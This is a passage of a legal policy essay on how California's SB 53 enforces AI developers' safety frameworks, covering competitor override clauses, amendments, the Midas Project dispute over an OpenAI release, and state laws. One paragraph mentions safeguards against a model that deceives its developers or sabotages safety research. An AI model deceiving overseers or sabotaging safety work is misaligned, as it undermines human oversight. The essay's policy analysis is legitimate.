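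The Attorney General might challenge the second seller's terms themselves. A framework has to describe how the developer applies safeguards, and a document that makes every safeguard optional arguably doesn't do that. It is unclear how far this argument would go. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, lists the level of detail in frameworks as one of the choices California faces.

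### One lowered safeguard, three texts

Suppose a developer's framework requires a filter that stops at least 95 of every 100 dangerous biology requests in a standard test. Customers complain that the filter blocks harmless questions, so the developer loosens it, and it now stops only 60. No rival has released anything dangerous.

If the framework lets the developer lower any safeguard at any time, for any reason, the developer still complies with it when it lowers one. The Attorney General could still look for false statements. If the developer kept telling the public in July that its filter stops 95 requests in 100, that might be a violation, but the developer could avoid further violations by correcting the figure without changing the filter.

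If the framework allows a lower safeguard only after a rival has released a dangerous model without comparable protection, the developer has violated it. The violation depends on whether the filter got weaker and whether any release met the condition, not on the developer's motives. The Attorney General has to prove that the filter got weaker, but it is less certain who must prove the absence of a release. The Legislature assigned a burden of proof for claims by employees who suffer retaliation, but not for exceptions that developers write into their frameworks. The burden would hardly matter in this example, since the developer could not name a release it had relied on.

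If the developer deletes the trigger on June 1 and loosens the filter on June 2, it has probably complied with the framework as amended. It then has until about July 1 to publish the new text and a justification, so the public may spend a month reading a rule that the developer has already dropped. By contrast, Pacific Bell's managers got about six months' notice before their policy ended. The Attorney General could argue that a developer must follow the published text until it publishes a new one, but the 30-day allowance seems to imply that a change can take effect before it is published.

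A developer that amends its framework can still violate the law. If the developer had loosened the filter on May 31, the later amendment would not excuse that change. If its justification cited a rival's release that the developer knew had never happened, the developer would have made a false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. The law does not define "material modification", as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out, but deleting the only restriction on lowering a safeguard would surely be one.

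A developer could limit its own power to amend its framework. The framework must describe how the developer makes updates, "including any criteria that trigger updates". If it ruled out any amendment that weakened the filter before a rival's release, such an amendment would arguably be a failure to comply. The duty to comply would then give the trigger a force that it lacked in *Asmus*. But SB 53 does not require a developer to restrict its amendments, and few company lawyers would recommend such a restriction.

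### The first dispute over a condition

In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI was treating the model as its first with High capability in cybersecurity, although it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the group said that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards at this level against a model that deceives its developers or sabotages safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have them.

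OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests suggested the model could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report it released with the model. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

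Because the override had a condition, critics could make a specific accusation, which they could not have done if it had been unconditional. OpenAI, however, could dispute what the condition was. The timing of the clarification is a little troubling, because a developer that can explain an unclear rule on the day it acts has much the same freedom as one that can amend the rule that day.

Outsiders also had to work from published reports. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. SB 53 does protect employees who work on the risk of serious safety incidents if they report a violation on reasonable grounds. If the framework contained a trigger, such an employee could report that nobody had checked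 the rival's model. If the override had no conditions, the employee would need reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities posed a specific and substantial danger to the public for that protection to apply.

### Separate documents for SB 53

The competitor clauses may not be in the documents that California enforces. OpenAI's clause is in section 4.3 of its Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's is in Appendix A of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but each company has published a separate document for SB 53.

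OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, identifies itself as the company's framework under the California law. It contains no competitor clause. Under its main rule, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. OpenAI decides what level of risk is acceptable. It must document its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they might stop holding, and this record could be valuable to a regulator.

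A rival's release could still influence the decision, since OpenAI's risk assessments may draw on market analyses and "insights from other deployed models". But two rules limit the argument that a rival has already caused the harm. Under the document, OpenAI measures a model's help to novices in biology against the tools available in 2021, so a rival's later release does not make OpenAI's model count as less capable. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes information that the public can get elsewhere, but only if the other source is not a foundation model (the broad kind of AI model that the law covers). A developer therefore cannot claim this exclusion by showing that a rival's chatbot gives out the same instructions.

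Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 and said that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. The announcement describes risk tiers, safeguards and incident response. It does not mention competitors, though a short summary might omit a clause about them. Anthropic also wrote that SB 53 would prevent companies from quietly abandoning their commitments "as competition intensifies". Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic openly removed its promise to pause from the voluntary policy. SB 53 would have allowed the same change in the compliance framework.

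The Attorney General could argue that the Preparedness Framework is enforceable too. The statutory definition covers any "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risk, and OpenAI writes that its two frameworks "together describe OpenAI's practices". OpenAI would answer that the law refers to a developer's framework in the singular, and that it has identified which framework that is. OpenAI probably has the stronger argument, at least since May.

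The rule against misleading statements is a more promising way to enforce the competitor clauses, because it covers what a developer says about managing catastrophic risk in *any* document. If OpenAI secretly lowered a safeguard when no rival had made a release that section 4.3 requires, then told the public it was following that section, the statement would be false. The same statement would be true if section 4.3 let OpenAI lower safeguards at will.

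### New York, Illinois and Congress

Two other states have adopted similar laws. New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on March 27, 2026. According to the law firm Davis Polk, large developers must implement, publish and follow their frameworks. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules under the act, so New York could in principle require more detail than California.

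Illinois followed in July with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) lists the dates its duties begin.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
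|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties a year later |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who enforces it | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Added oversight | Protected reports by employees | Office with power to make rules | Annual independent audit |

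The audit addresses the objection that nobody checks compliance. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in an earlier version than the one the governor signed, gives the auditor access to unredacted materials and requires a report on any material deviation and the reasons for it. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and may not make the auditor's pay depend on the results.

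An auditor can check much more under a trigger than under an unconditioned override. If a developer lowered its filter under a trigger, the auditor could ask which rival release the developer relied on, who tested the rival's model and when. Under an unconditioned override, the auditor would have to report that the developer had complied, however reckless the decision was.

Congress could displace these laws, and SB 53 gives way to any federal law that preempts it. A June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September, senators were negotiating another draft that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*,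 2026). In November, Singer and colleagues still described the federal government as grappling with these questions. If Congress replaced the duty to follow a framework with a general duty of care, the wording of a developer's framework would matter mainly as evidence.

### A framework as evidence of reasonable care

If an AI model contributes to someone's injury, the victim might sue its developer for negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. The victim doesn't need a promise from the developer, but does need to show what reasonable care required.

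SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk only determines which risks a framework must address, so Brookings goes too far in suggesting that it creates a duty of care that courts can evaluate. The California Legislature also found that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care", but that finding does not require them to do so. The Legislature did provide that SB 53 does not limit rights or remedies under existing law, so victims can still bring negligence claims on whatever terms applied before.

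American courts commonly let a jury hear that a company broke its own safety rule. The rule helps to show that the company foresaw the danger and could have taken the precaution. It usually does not set the legal standard, since a company may choose to be more careful than the law requires, and a company that follows a lax rule can still be careless.

Suppose the developer in the earlier example loosens its filter, and a man then uses the model to make a toxin and poisons several people. If the framework had a trigger, the victims could show that the developer had decided in advance when a weaker filter would be acceptable, and that those conditions had not been met. They would need the framework, the test results and evidence that no rival release had occurred, but not the developer's private reasons.

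If the override had no conditions, they could not show that the developer broke any rule. They would need experts to testify about what a reasonable developer would have done, and the developer would have its own experts.

But the override would not protect the developer from liability. Unlike the seller who agreed to Steiner's "absolute and sole discretion", the poisoned victims had not agreed to anything, so a jury could still find that no reasonable company would have weakened the filter. For the same reason, amending the framework on June 1 would help the developer less in the victims' lawsuit than under SB 53. The victims could put the old text and the published justification in evidence and ask why the developer suddenly considered a 60% filter safe.

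The plaintiffs would still have to prove causation. The developer might argue that the poisoner's requests would have got past the old filter too, or that he could have used another company's model. The second argument is weak if no rival has released an unprotected model, and that same fact shows that the trigger had not occurred.

California law also presumes negligence in some cases where a defendant has broken a statute designed to prevent the kind of injury that followed. Victims could try to invoke this presumption if a developer violated SB 53. The developer would reply that the Legislature's stated purpose was transparency, and a court might well agree. The Daily Herald reports that Illinois lawmakers added a statement that SB 315 creates no pathway for private citizens to sue. That prevents a claim under the act itself, but it does not necessarily stop victims from using a framework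 as evidence in an ordinary negligence case.

Federal preemption could also remove this route. Anthropic has argued in a policy paper that federal AI law should not displace state statutory or common-law claims, including negligence.

### Does this reward developers for promising less?

If a definite rule is easier to enforce than a promise that leaves the developer free to choose, a cautious lawyer will advise a developer to publish as few definite rules as possible. The developer with the 95% filter and a narrow trigger risks a penalty and gives victims useful evidence. Its rival, which promises "appropriate" safeguards and reserves the right to change them, does neither, so the law would treat the more careful company worse.

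The companies' documents give this objection some support. OpenAI designed its compliance document to meet "baseline legal requirements" and kept the more specific competitor clause elsewhere. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Nolan that SB 53 requires little: a company adopts a plan of its choice, changes it as needed, and must not violate it or lie about it. A developer could reduce its obligations further by writing a vaguer plan.

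The objection is weaker in negligence cases. A vague framework gives victims less to quote, but they can quote other developers' frameworks to show which precautions were practicable. If four competitors all promised to keep their biology filters unless a specified event occurred, the fifth would have to explain why it had promised nothing. A company's own rule is also usually not the legal standard, so a careful developer that breaks its own rule can still argue that it wasn't negligent.

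It would be better for the statute to require some minimum content, so that a developer cannot escape the penalty by promising less. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI asked California to go further and require monitoring of models during development and stronger cybersecurity, although it had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI company, warned that such rules could burden smaller developers and protect established ones, but acknowledged that they might be necessary.

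A narrower requirement would have much smaller drawbacks. California could let developers choose their safeguards but require them to name, in every override clause, the event that permits its use, and to publish their evidence when they rely on the clause. It would also have to stop developers from avoiding these limits by amending their frameworks, perhaps by making them publish any weaker safeguard 30 days before it takes effect instead of up to 30 days after.
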